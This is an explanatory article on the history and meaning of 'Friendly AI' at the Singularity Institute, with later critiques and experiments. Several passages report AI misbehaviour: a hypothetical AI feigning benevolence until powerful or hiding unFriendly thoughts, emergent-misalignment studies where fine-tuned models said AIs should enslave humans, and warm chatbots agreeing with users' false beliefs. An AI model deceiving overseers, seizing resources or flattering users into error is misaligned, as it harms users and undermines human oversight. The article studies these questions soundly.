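# Friendly AI at the Singularity Institute, and why the name was dropped

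## The Singularity Institute and the origin of the term

Around 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, began using the term "Friendly AI" for the problem of designing a machine that is far more intelligent than any person and that benefits people without harming them. The capital F marked a technical sense, distinct from a warm manner. For more than a decade, the term referred to both the machine and the study of how to build it. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and from 2014 researchers moved to other terms, chiefly "alignment".

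Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was twenty and had been writing about superhuman AI since his teens. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, provided the first funding. American charities state their main purpose on an annual return, Form 990. For 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

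### The basic vocabulary

*Superintelligence* means a mind that far outdoes the best human minds at practically everything that takes thought, such as a single machine that is a better physicist than any physicist and a better negotiator than any diplomat. The *Singularity*, a word the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used in this context in 1993, is the point at which such minds first exist and human experience stops being much of a guide. An engineer can guess roughly what her field will achieve in ten years because people like her will be doing the work, but she loses that basis for guessing once minds far beyond hers take over.

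A *seed AI* is a program whose task is to improve its own design. Suppose it starts as a mediocre programmer. It rewrites its own code and becomes a fairly good one, then finds improvements it missed before. If this cycle runs very fast, the result is a *hard takeoff*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) put the time to superintelligence at weeks or hours in a hard takeoff and months or years in a slow one. In a hard takeoff, a system that matches an ordinary engineer might within a month become too advanced for anyone to check.

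A *goal system* is the part of a mind that represents how the world should be and selects actions accordingly. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72 to keep the house near 73. The thermostat does this without anything resembling thought. A mind also has a picture of the world as it is, a picture of the world as desired, and a prediction of what each available action would do. In his worked example, taking an action has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has a desirability of 8.94, so the mind takes the action.

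A *supergoal* is a goal that a mind holds for its own sake, while a *subgoal* is one it holds only because it expects the subgoal to serve another goal. Someone who wants to be home for dinner wants a train ticket, but if a friend offers a lift, they no longer want the ticket and still want to be home for dinner. Yudkowsky's scheme had the same structure, in which preparatory steps took their desirability from the action they prepared for. The supergoal therefore matters a great deal, and somebody has to choose it.

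### Yudkowsky's earlier view

Until 2000, Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do and then do it, so nobody had to make it friendly. He made this claim in the late 1990s in an online FAQ about the meaning of life. The LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found* quotes the key passage, in which he claims that an AI that starts from a "blank-slate goal system" can reason its way to goals. The post's writer still holds this view and regrets that Yudkowsky gave it up.

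He reconstructed his argument for going ahead on this basis in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. The argument, slightly expanded, is that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it better than people could, so building one is the right thing to do. If life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so that possibility cannot count against building one. One may therefore ignore that possibility and proceed as though life has a meaning. It seemed to follow that nobody on Earth had a justified conflict of interest over the Singularity.

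Yudkowsky later traced the error to having equated, without examination, what is right with what would compel any mind. A machine could predict perfectly which acts people call cruel and still have no tendency to avoid them, because the prediction does not supply a motive. In another essay on Read the Sequences, he wrote that his younger self had taken "a mysterious view of morality". As long as rightness stayed mysterious, he did not have to ask how it would get from the universe into a program's choices.

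### How he gave it up

Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned the half of his argument that had seemed harmless, which dealt with the possibility that life is meaningless. In 2000 he realized that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if that were true. On his premises, this preference would carry no moral weight, because nothing does in a meaningless world. But it already gave them a reason to oppose his project and support one that catered to it. This was a conflict of interest, which his argument was supposed to have ruled out.

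Yudkowsky was particularly concerned about Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money to build a machine that Atkins would have reason to regret. He therefore began to consider how to give an AI a fallback morality, to be used if it found none by its own reasoning. He thought this was a minor repair to an otherwise sound theory.

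Friendly AI began as a backup plan and remained one for a time. Yudkowsky first published *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* on 24 September 2008, and a summary accompanying a LessWrong rerun of the post describes Friendly AI as a contingency plan and a "line of retreat". This fallback let him admit that his old theory was increasingly likely to be wrong without having to say outright that it was.

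The full break came later, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, from the same series, Yudkowsky traced it to a science-fiction story he never finished. The plot needed a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection, which also produce improbable results, as opposites. The third case made him look for what all three shared. His answer was the *optimization process*, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

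On this view, an intelligence will pursue whatever goal its builders have given it, good or bad. Yudkowsky had earlier recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, arguing that if you did not know whether one design would be Friendly, you should use another that you knew would be. He had been unsure whether a superintelligence could be devoted to something as pointless as paperclips, but now he thought that it plainly could. He also re-examined his own 1997 goal system and concluded that, to the extent that the design was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose equipment, computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This is presumably because a machine still looking for its goal would keep collecting the means to pursue any goal and never use them.

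The dates of this change are uncertain. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from September 2008, Yudkowsky placed the realisation in late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the LessWrong page by Yudkowsky and Ruby that introduces the series, gives 2003 for the final step and roughly 2000 to 2003 for the whole change. He warned his readers that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and one of them replied that most of it had happened about a year earlier than he said. These recollections were written years later to teach a lesson about stubbornness, and they are not a reliable guide to the exact month. The start of the story has independent support, since the mailing lists show him working on Friendly AI by the autumn of 2000. By all of these dates, except perhaps the reader's, he wrote the subject's founding document partway through the change, after he had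 stopped trusting a superintelligence to find morality unaided but before he decided that the old plan would have been fatal.

### The phrase and the first publications

Most of the early discussion took place on two mailing lists. Yudkowsky and Atkins had met on the Extropians list, which belonged to a movement of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits. The other list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was for discussing superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Its first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

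By Yudkowsky's account, the phrase can be traced to September 2000. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, on 18 April 2001, he reminded the Extropians that "back in September" he had announced a pause in a longer paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write "a small subpaper called 'Friendly AI'". Version 2.2.0 of the longer paper had come out on 7 September, so the announcement may well date from about then. If Yudkowsky also remembered correctly that Atkins was already funding the institute when the first doubt arose, the doubt and the name probably both date from the institute's first two months. The word "Friendly" on the Form 990 does not prove that the founders were using the term on 27 July, because a charity files the form after the year it covers.

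The subpaper had grown to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, of which it was formally chapter 4. Yudkowsky gave its size as his excuse for an eight-month wait. In April he released an "open commentary" version for the academic and futurist communities, and asked readers to check a list of frequent questions before sending in their own. The table of contents shows an already well-developed vocabulary, with "FAI" as an abbreviation, "unFriendly AI" as the opposite, and a heading about "evangelizing Friendliness".

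The institute published the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 14 June 2001 and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* the next day, after several intermediate drafts. The *Guidelines* gave the institute's recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including design features that existing projects might soon need so that they could be made Friendly later. *Creating Friendly AI* explained the theory behind them. It was now a separate work of near book length, about 280 pages in the edition that MIRI later typeset, including some 45 pages of glossary. Yudkowsky had tidied it since April, for example by dropping the word "secret" from a section on "the secret actual definition of Friendliness". The front matter included praise from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology. The institute issued the work itself, so these endorsements do not amount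 to peer review.

### An institute that meant to build the machine

The founders meant the word "create" in the mission statement literally. The institute intended to write a seed AI, make it Friendly, and set it running. It offered advice to other developers in the *Guidelines*, but did not see itself mainly as an adviser or critic. By Yudkowsky's later account, the plan in 2001 was to start coding as soon as there was enough money. On 23 July 2001, five weeks after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, the institute began developing a programming language for the project, called Flare, under Dmitriy Myshkin. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

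The institute hoped for very little from governments, which reflects the same ambition. The policy chapter of Yudkowsky's treatise assesses three courses of action. Its table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether) with minus signs, and selective support for projects with a plus sign.

The realisation that Yudkowsky dated to late 2002 changed his timetable for building an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he had fully intended to build the AI of his early proposals, but now had to say "I'm not ready to write code," an admission that lowers a person's standing in his field. He would not go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. A commenter on the essay, Shane, objected that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness before building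 an AI was unlikely to finish first. This objection is serious for an institute that planned to build the AI itself, but much less so for one that hoped to supply a theory to whoever did.

Yudkowsky kept the larger aim. In April 2003 he wrote on SL4 that the institute needed bright programmers. In 2013 he met with a group that advises on large charitable grants. According to Open Philanthropy's record of the meeting, *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness by itself and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". By then the first step was to gather people who could map the remaining theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

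## "Friendly" as a technical term and as an everyday word

Yudkowsky opens the second chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* by defining "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term covers systems that have only just reached that ability and systems far beyond it. The definition doesn't mention tone, feelings or manners. Much of the later confusion came from people, and the institute itself, reading these qualities into the term.

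### What the definition requires

A Friendly AI has to benefit people and also avoid harming them. An idle machine doesn't qualify because it benefits nobody, and a machine that cures malaria by infecting unwilling prisoners doesn't qualify because it harms them. The definition gives no rule for cases where benefit and harm come together, as they do in most surgery. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's website published the institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), six weeks before the book came out. The introduction requires only that an AI's actions be beneficial "on the whole", so a large benefit can outweigh a small harm.

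Because the definition mentions real-world plans, it excludes a thermostat, which makes no plans, and a chess program, which plans only moves on a board. It includes a program that runs a city's traffic lights and works out for itself how to prevent accidents. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, every AI of 2001 fell outside the definition because all of them were tools that made no independent decisions capable of harming or benefiting anyone.

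"Friendly" as a technical term sets no upper limit on the AI's intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore excluded any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. For example, suppose the builders keep a machine honest by telling it, falsely, that a second machine audits everything it does. This works only until the machine is intelligent enough to check.

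He also said the term meant "a set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'" and did not imply any particular internal mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship instincts. The technical term therefore still depends on what people ordinarily call friendly.

Which behaviours count as Friendly depends on the facts. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side was actually safer, so nobody could specify the Friendly action in advance.

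Although the definition concerns behaviour, the design work concerned motives. *What is Friendly AI?* rejects restraining an AI with layers of safeguards and holds that if the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, its builders have already lost. The two positions are compatible because good behaviour is the aim, and a machine's goals might keep its behaviour good when nobody can supervise it.

### Four cases

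An assistant with a pleasant manner might remember your children's names and, when you mention chest pain, tell you not to worry. It would be friendly in the everyday sense. But if the pain is a heart attack, the assistant has done harm, and an AI that regularly acted this way would not be Friendly in the technical sense.

An AI traffic controller might communicate only in error codes and ignore every pleasantry, yet halve road deaths and do no damage elsewhere. It would meet the 2001 definition within its job, although nobody would call it friendly in the everyday sense.

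In the book, Yudkowsky wrote that most scenarios in which an AI kills a human would count as unFriendly. He then asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested death with informed consent. He left the question open, and his definition of Friendliness doesn't settle it, because the answer depends on the moral question of whether the doctor harms his patient. But by allowing for extenuating circumstances, he separated Friendliness from a flat ban on killing like the one in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He granted that such a ban has a strong instinctive appeal, since any exception might be misused.

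In the last case, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The AI converts the Solar System into computing hardware and kills all humans in the process. It bears nobody any ill will and might even be polite, but it is still unFriendly, because unFriendliness includes indifference as well as hostility.

Yudkowsky had a sceptic present this case to argue that any one-paragraph definition of Friendliness will go wrong. He replied that the story shocks an audience only because everyone in the room, including the sceptic, already knows that the outcome is unfriendly. People therefore have the judgement that the short definition lacks, and an AI that fully understood that judgement might need no design compromises. This answers the complaint about short definitions, but it does not show that an AI with this understanding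 would act on it, a gap Yudkowsky later found in his earlier view.

### How the institute blurred its own term

*What is Friendly AI?* describes a Friendly AI as "benevolent rather than malevolent; nice rather than hostile", which are words for a personality. But the same article calls reasoning by analogy with humans exactly the wrong way to think about the subject, and compares hoping that human traits will appear in source code by themselves to expecting pepperoni pizzas to grow on palm trees. Readers therefore have to set aside the usual meaning of "nice" a few paragraphs after reading it. "Hostile" is also a poor word for the opposite, since the machine in the Riemann case is not hostile to anyone.

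The book has the same problem. Yudkowsky denied that the term implied human friendship instincts, but he called one chapter "Design of Friendship Systems", titled a section "Friendship Structure", and referred to the people who would do the work as Friendship programmers. When Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig included the idea in their standard AI textbook, they described friendliness as a desire not to harm humans, which makes it a feeling rather than a kind of conduct.

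In a later essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be good to know "how to build a nice AI", and explained that he capitalised "Friendly" to avoid confusion with the intuitive sense. The capital letter helps readers, but people can't hear it in a lecture or an interview, and newspapers drop it.

### One name for several things

Even people who ignored the everyday sense of "Friendly" did not always mean the same thing by the term. On the discussion site LessWrong, *tabooing* a word means banning it from an argument so that everyone has to say what they mean by it. The post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, written while the institute still had its old name, applied this to the institute's own vocabulary. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, had said in a dialogue with the AI researcher Pei Wang that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible".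 The post questioned how it could be incoherent, since an AI whose actions are beneficial on the whole might be hard to build but is hardly an incoherent idea.

The post and its comments contain at least four meanings:

- A kind of behaviour, as in the 2001 definition and on the institute's web page.
- A field of knowledge, and also its product. The essay on global risk used the term for a body of technique and for "an AI created with specified motivations".
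- An assurance of safety. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote of AI systems "designed to be of low risk", and the post's writer wondered whether Muehlhauser had meant "provably friendly".
- One specific design. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon required "a stable, desirable utility function", meaning a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes, and in 2002 Ben Goertzel treated Friendly AI as Yudkowsky's particular approach, which he set beside his own.

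These differences can determine whether an argument holds. Armstrong and his co-authors argued that anyone who could design a friendly *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, could most likely design a friendly AI without that restriction. The argument makes sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but not if it means low risk, since an oracle might be low risk only because its builders have locked it in. One of the three replied in the comments that they had meant the utility function, and apologised for not making it clear.

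The post's writer worried more that switching between a broad and a narrow meaning could take the place of an argument for the narrow one. Everybody wants AI that benefits people, but few would agree so readily to a machine that maximises a single function over the whole future. Muehlhauser's answer shows how close the two meanings were. He wrote that Friendly AI may be impossible if a beneficial superintelligence requires something like coherent extrapolated volition and nobody can make sense of extrapolating and combining human values. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on its first premise, which an outsider would want to see defended.

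One commenter thought the vagueness was deliberate, a way to win agreement before people knew what they were agreeing to. Another compared the term to "quicksort", the name of a method for sorting lists, and argued that knowing exactly what "quicksort" means requires knowing how to write it, so nobody could fully understand "Friendly AI" before it existed. A third replied that "Friendly AI" corresponds to what someone wants from a sorting program, which they can state before they have a method and which may turn out to be unattainable. The third commenter has the stronger argument, because the 2001 definition is a rough specification, and a specification can be clear or unclear whether or not anyone can meet it.

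### Philosophers who took the word literally

In 2020 the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson defined "friendly AI" in terms of actual friendship. They wrote about near-future machines that keep people company, and began with the example of CIMON, a talking robot on the International Space Station. In 2018 it kept playing an astronaut's favourite song after he told it to stop, accused him of being mean and asked whether he didn't like being there with it.

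Aristotle distinguished friendships based on mutual admiration, on pleasure and on advantage. Fröding and Peterson ruled out the first for machines because machines lack the reciprocity it requires. They thought a machine could still imitate enough features of the other two to offer what they called "as-if friendship", either as a companion to one person or as a promoter of the common good that, for example, suggests taking the bus on a rainy morning. They contrasted both with machines that behave like slaves. They objected to these because of their effect on people, not out of concern for the machines' welfare. They argued that people who spend their days giving orders to something that resembles a person may lose practice in the virtues and treat other people worse.

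Fröding and Peterson's usage has little to do with human extinction, but it overlaps with Yudkowsky's in two ways. Like him, they judged a machine by its behaviour and rejected an absolute rule against harm, since a friendly AI might have to hurt a drunk man slightly to keep him from driving. They were less consistent about honesty, because they said that a friendly AI need not confront an addict, since only a true friend owes him that, but later expected a friendly companion to contradict and reprimand its user. They also claimed that their approach had an advantage over attempts to give machines the right values, because programmers could train a machine on examples of virtuous conduct without first listing the values behind it. Somebody would still have to choose the examples, and that choice depends on values.

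In his 2021 reply, Oliver Li did not object to friendly machines but doubted that they would improve anyone's character. An adult with settled habits will hardly change because a robot is pleasant, and a cruel one may behave worse on learning that the robot feels nothing. A child might learn from a friendly robot, as from a servile one, that mistreating it hurts nobody. Li's most original point is that machines could also end good habits in the people they replace. In Sweden, automatic doors have nearly ended the habit of holding a door for someone who needs it, and robot carers could do the same to the habits that people acquire by looking after children and the old. Both Li's argument and the one he was answering are armchair reasoning about psychology. Li did note a different and plainer reason to want an AI at or above the human level to be friendly, which is that it should not threaten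 humanity.

Others criticised the institute's proposal itself. In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather asked how anyone could expect good behaviour from such an alien being, judged the analysis in *Creating Friendly AI* insufficient and offered another approach. A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva used the everyday meaning of "friend" to criticise the technical term. Its writer feared a "friendly AI" that did not understand what "friend" means. Such a machine would lack *philia* (Greek for friendship) and might be rational without being reasonable. Yudkowsky would have denied that the machine needed to feel friendship, but he did want it to grasp the judgements people make about friendly conduct, so the two disagreed less than the post suggests.

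### An experiment on warmth

By the mid-2020s, companies were training chatbots to sound caring, and researchers could measure how this affected their accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people so that they sounded like a close, supportive friend, without changing any facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. All five date from 2024 and are far behind the systems of late 2026.

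The revised study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), tested the models on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Before the training, the models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. The training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, but it grew to 11.9 when the user said they were sad and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In the study's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

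The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, and the press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) uses the phrase "up to 30% less accurate". The averages are a better guide to the usual effect. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) adds an example similar to the charming assistant above. Most models dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, but a warmer one may call it fascinating. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) announced the findings, and its headline uses "Friendly AI" only in the everyday sense.

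Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the training had simply damaged the models. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on one test. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Two of the cold models were about as accurate as their originals, and the third, the larger Llama, was slightly more accurate. All three made consistently fewer errors than the warm models.

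A follow-up, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), disputes the cause. The team trained three models on a much larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source. One version kept the chatbot's original wording and another used the warm rewriting. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three tasks that both teams used.

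| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: original / warm | Qwen3-8B: original / warm | DeepSeek-R1: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the unaltered conversations did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between chatty, many-turn training data and short factual tests. This fits their results but does not easily explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate after training on the same data as the warm ones. The two teams used different amounts of data and mostly different models, and the question remains open.

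Their second experiment had results less favorable to warmth than their title suggests. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples matched to the tests, and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts either always warmly or in a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20.

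Research on role-play also has mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that a more agreeable persona was associated with more flattery of the user's opinions in 9 of 13 models, but that most models flattered less with a persona than without one. So a warm manner does not reliably make a model less truthful, but it isn't evidence of truthfulness either. The second point is enough to justify leaving manner out of the 2001 definition.

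## What the proposal assumed about AI and its builders

The 2001 definition asked for good behaviour without giving a reason to expect it. The institute's case that Friendly AI was necessary, and that a small group of programmers could build it, rested on five premises:

- An AI has no motives except those that its design gives it.
- A single seed AI may become superintelligent within weeks or hours.
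- Nobody can restrain it after that, so its motives have to be right beforehand.
- Programmers can inspect and shape the system that holds its goals.
- Helping Friendly AI along does more good than regulating AI or giving it up.

Yudkowsky argued for all five premises in different chapters of *Creating Friendly AI*. Those about speed and restraint made the work urgent, and those about motives and inspection made it look possible.

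### Motives that nobody designed

Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A person's blood races and their fists close before they have decided anything, because natural selection gave humans the reflex to hit back. A very young AI would notice only that something had hit it, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. With a little more experience of people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. Before deciding to hit back, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, that the human saw the whole machine as one target, and that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back.

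He also argued that an AI would not be selfish by default. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the self, but a program's goals would do so only if somebody designed them that way. An AI might look after its own memory chips as a person looks after a computer, because they are useful for its work. He traced resentment of low status to a long history of tribal politics, which an AI would lack, so he called the robot rebellions of fiction absurd.

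People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would adopt retaliation anyway because it is useful. He replied that retaliation would then be a subgoal, which the AI would drop whenever it stopped serving the supergoal. Making it an instinct would save perhaps 0.01% or 1% of the reaction time and cause the AI to retaliate even when doing so was harmful. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a brain needs ready-made reactions, but an AI on a processor running at two billion steps a second has time to work out its reasons again.

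A harder problem is that an AI, like the one in the Riemann case, can be dangerous without any human motive. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. Such an AI might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because it could not pursue its goals if somebody destroyed it. The premise therefore rules out spite but not theft or deceit, which can serve almost any goal.

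Yudkowsky imagined an AI that people would program. Companies make language models by training a neural network to predict huge amounts of human text, then training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. The text is full of people who bear grudges and want power, so the model hardly starts as a blank slate. Yudkowsky came close to this case in a footnote to the 2001 book, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve from human literature the idea of punching back, but might instead burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it.

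In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily training can bring out unwanted traits. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure in those examples, so the model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly plant such code.

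Follow-up studies found larger effects. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley's team reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network.

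A model can generate the statement that AIs should rule without having any lasting wish to rule. Still, the GPT-4o experiment weakens the premise as a practical guide, because the researchers had put no hostile opinions into the training examples. Yudkowsky was right that such traits need a source. Here the source was probably the human writing from which the model had learned everything else, and its builders had not chosen those traits one by one.

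### One AI, improving fast

Yudkowsky argued that the designer of a Friendly AI should plan for events that a cautious forecaster would call far-fetched. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where someone forecasting income prudently assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing the bridge prudently assumes ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He set out his "conservative" assumptions for Friendly AI in two tables, condensed here into one.

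| Matter | Assumption that makes the job easier | "Conservative" assumption for Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or real-world trials | Rapid and self-directed, with no human input |
| Starting point | Near-human intelligence | A self-modifying system without general intelligence |
| Time needed | Months or years to pass the human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
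| Changes that Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| Power | The AI needs human cooperation | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| First version | Someone can pull the plug | One unrecoverable error is too many |
| Thoughts | People can observe them | The AI could probably hide unFriendly ones |
| Goal system | The AI lacks the skill to rewrite it | The AI understands it and can change it at will |
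| Number of AIs | One | Many, any one of which could do severe damage |
| Programmers | They fully understand the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

Yudkowsky justified this partly by the size of the stakes. An AI that controls traffic could affect a few million lives, while a superintelligence with nanotechnology, machinery that can build things atom by atom, could affect billions. If each outcome is weighted by its probability and the number of lives affected, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence matters as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky said he did not follow this arithmetic strictly, and he warned that a designer can always add pessimistic assumptions until the problem becomes impossible.

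He assumed a fast takeoff as a safety margin, but he also expected one. He thought the most likely future was a single seed AI with an extremely fast takeoff, although his table lists a single AI among the easier assumptions.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, disputed the forecast and much that followed from it. He knew the institute from the inside. In 2008 it had helped to fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, and he had held the title of Director of Research. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from what people in the institute's circle told him. The website IEET reposted the essay, in which the argument has four steps:

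- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them would soon drift away from them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved Friendly will probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

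Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the steps. He found the claim about random minds plausible, though he thought broad intelligence might bring some empathy with it. He doubted that values are fragile, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. That would give people time to build artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide together whether to continue or pause. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people using early systems for destruction.

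That same year, the institute explained why it expected a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that each improvement helps an AI find the next one, but that the easiest improvements come first. They thought the acceleration would probably win. They added that if software is what holds AI back, there may already be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies when the software arrives. They also suggested that humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, may be the least intelligent that could. These are reasons to take a fast takeoff seriously, but none of them shows how fast it would be, and Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the rate is hard to estimate.

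The disagreement was narrower than the essay's title implies. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with a list of things the two agreed on, including that humanity is on a risky course in general.

So far, events have followed Goertzel's expectation more closely. Several companies have released long series of models, and researchers have studied the early ones in detail, including their moral behaviour. Hardware has also mattered more than the institute expected, since training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. But companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for later models, which is part of the cycle that a seed AI was meant to complete alone. Gradual progress to the human level also doesn't show how long the next stage would take.

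### Right the first time

Yudkowsky wanted the first version to be correct enough to recover from its programmers' mistakes, which he thought were nearly certain. Because he expected the machine to outgrow any outside restraint, the programmers had to avoid mistakes that would stop it from accepting correction.

The most influential criticism of this plan came from a potential donor. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend the institute. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a seemingly airtight argument that its goals were Friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. If the institute then switched the machine on, he put the probability of an outcome as bad as an unFriendly AI would cause at more than 90%.

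Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he explained his pessimism by quoting a comment from Wei Dai. Dai noted that security proofs in cryptography still go wrong after decades of research, either because the proof contains an error or because it uses the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky thought the builders of a Friendly AI might likewise formalise their values badly, or formalise them perfectly when the values themselves lead to disaster. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that causes no trouble until it has changed much of that world. He added that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk everything on an untested theory.

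This objection shares the premise that there may be no second try, but its conclusion is that the institute should not want to make the first. Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2001, because he wanted an AI that expects its own goals to contain errors, and such an AI would accept some feedback after the start. But the part that makes it accept correction would still have to work the first time.

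Karnofsky proposed building a *tool AI*, which calculates which action would best achieve some result and then explains the calculation, instead of an *agent*, which carries the action out. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so they could leave out the acting. He expected such a tool to be far safer and almost as useful, and thought it might even help solve the problem of Friendliness. The institute had published practically nothing on the idea. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

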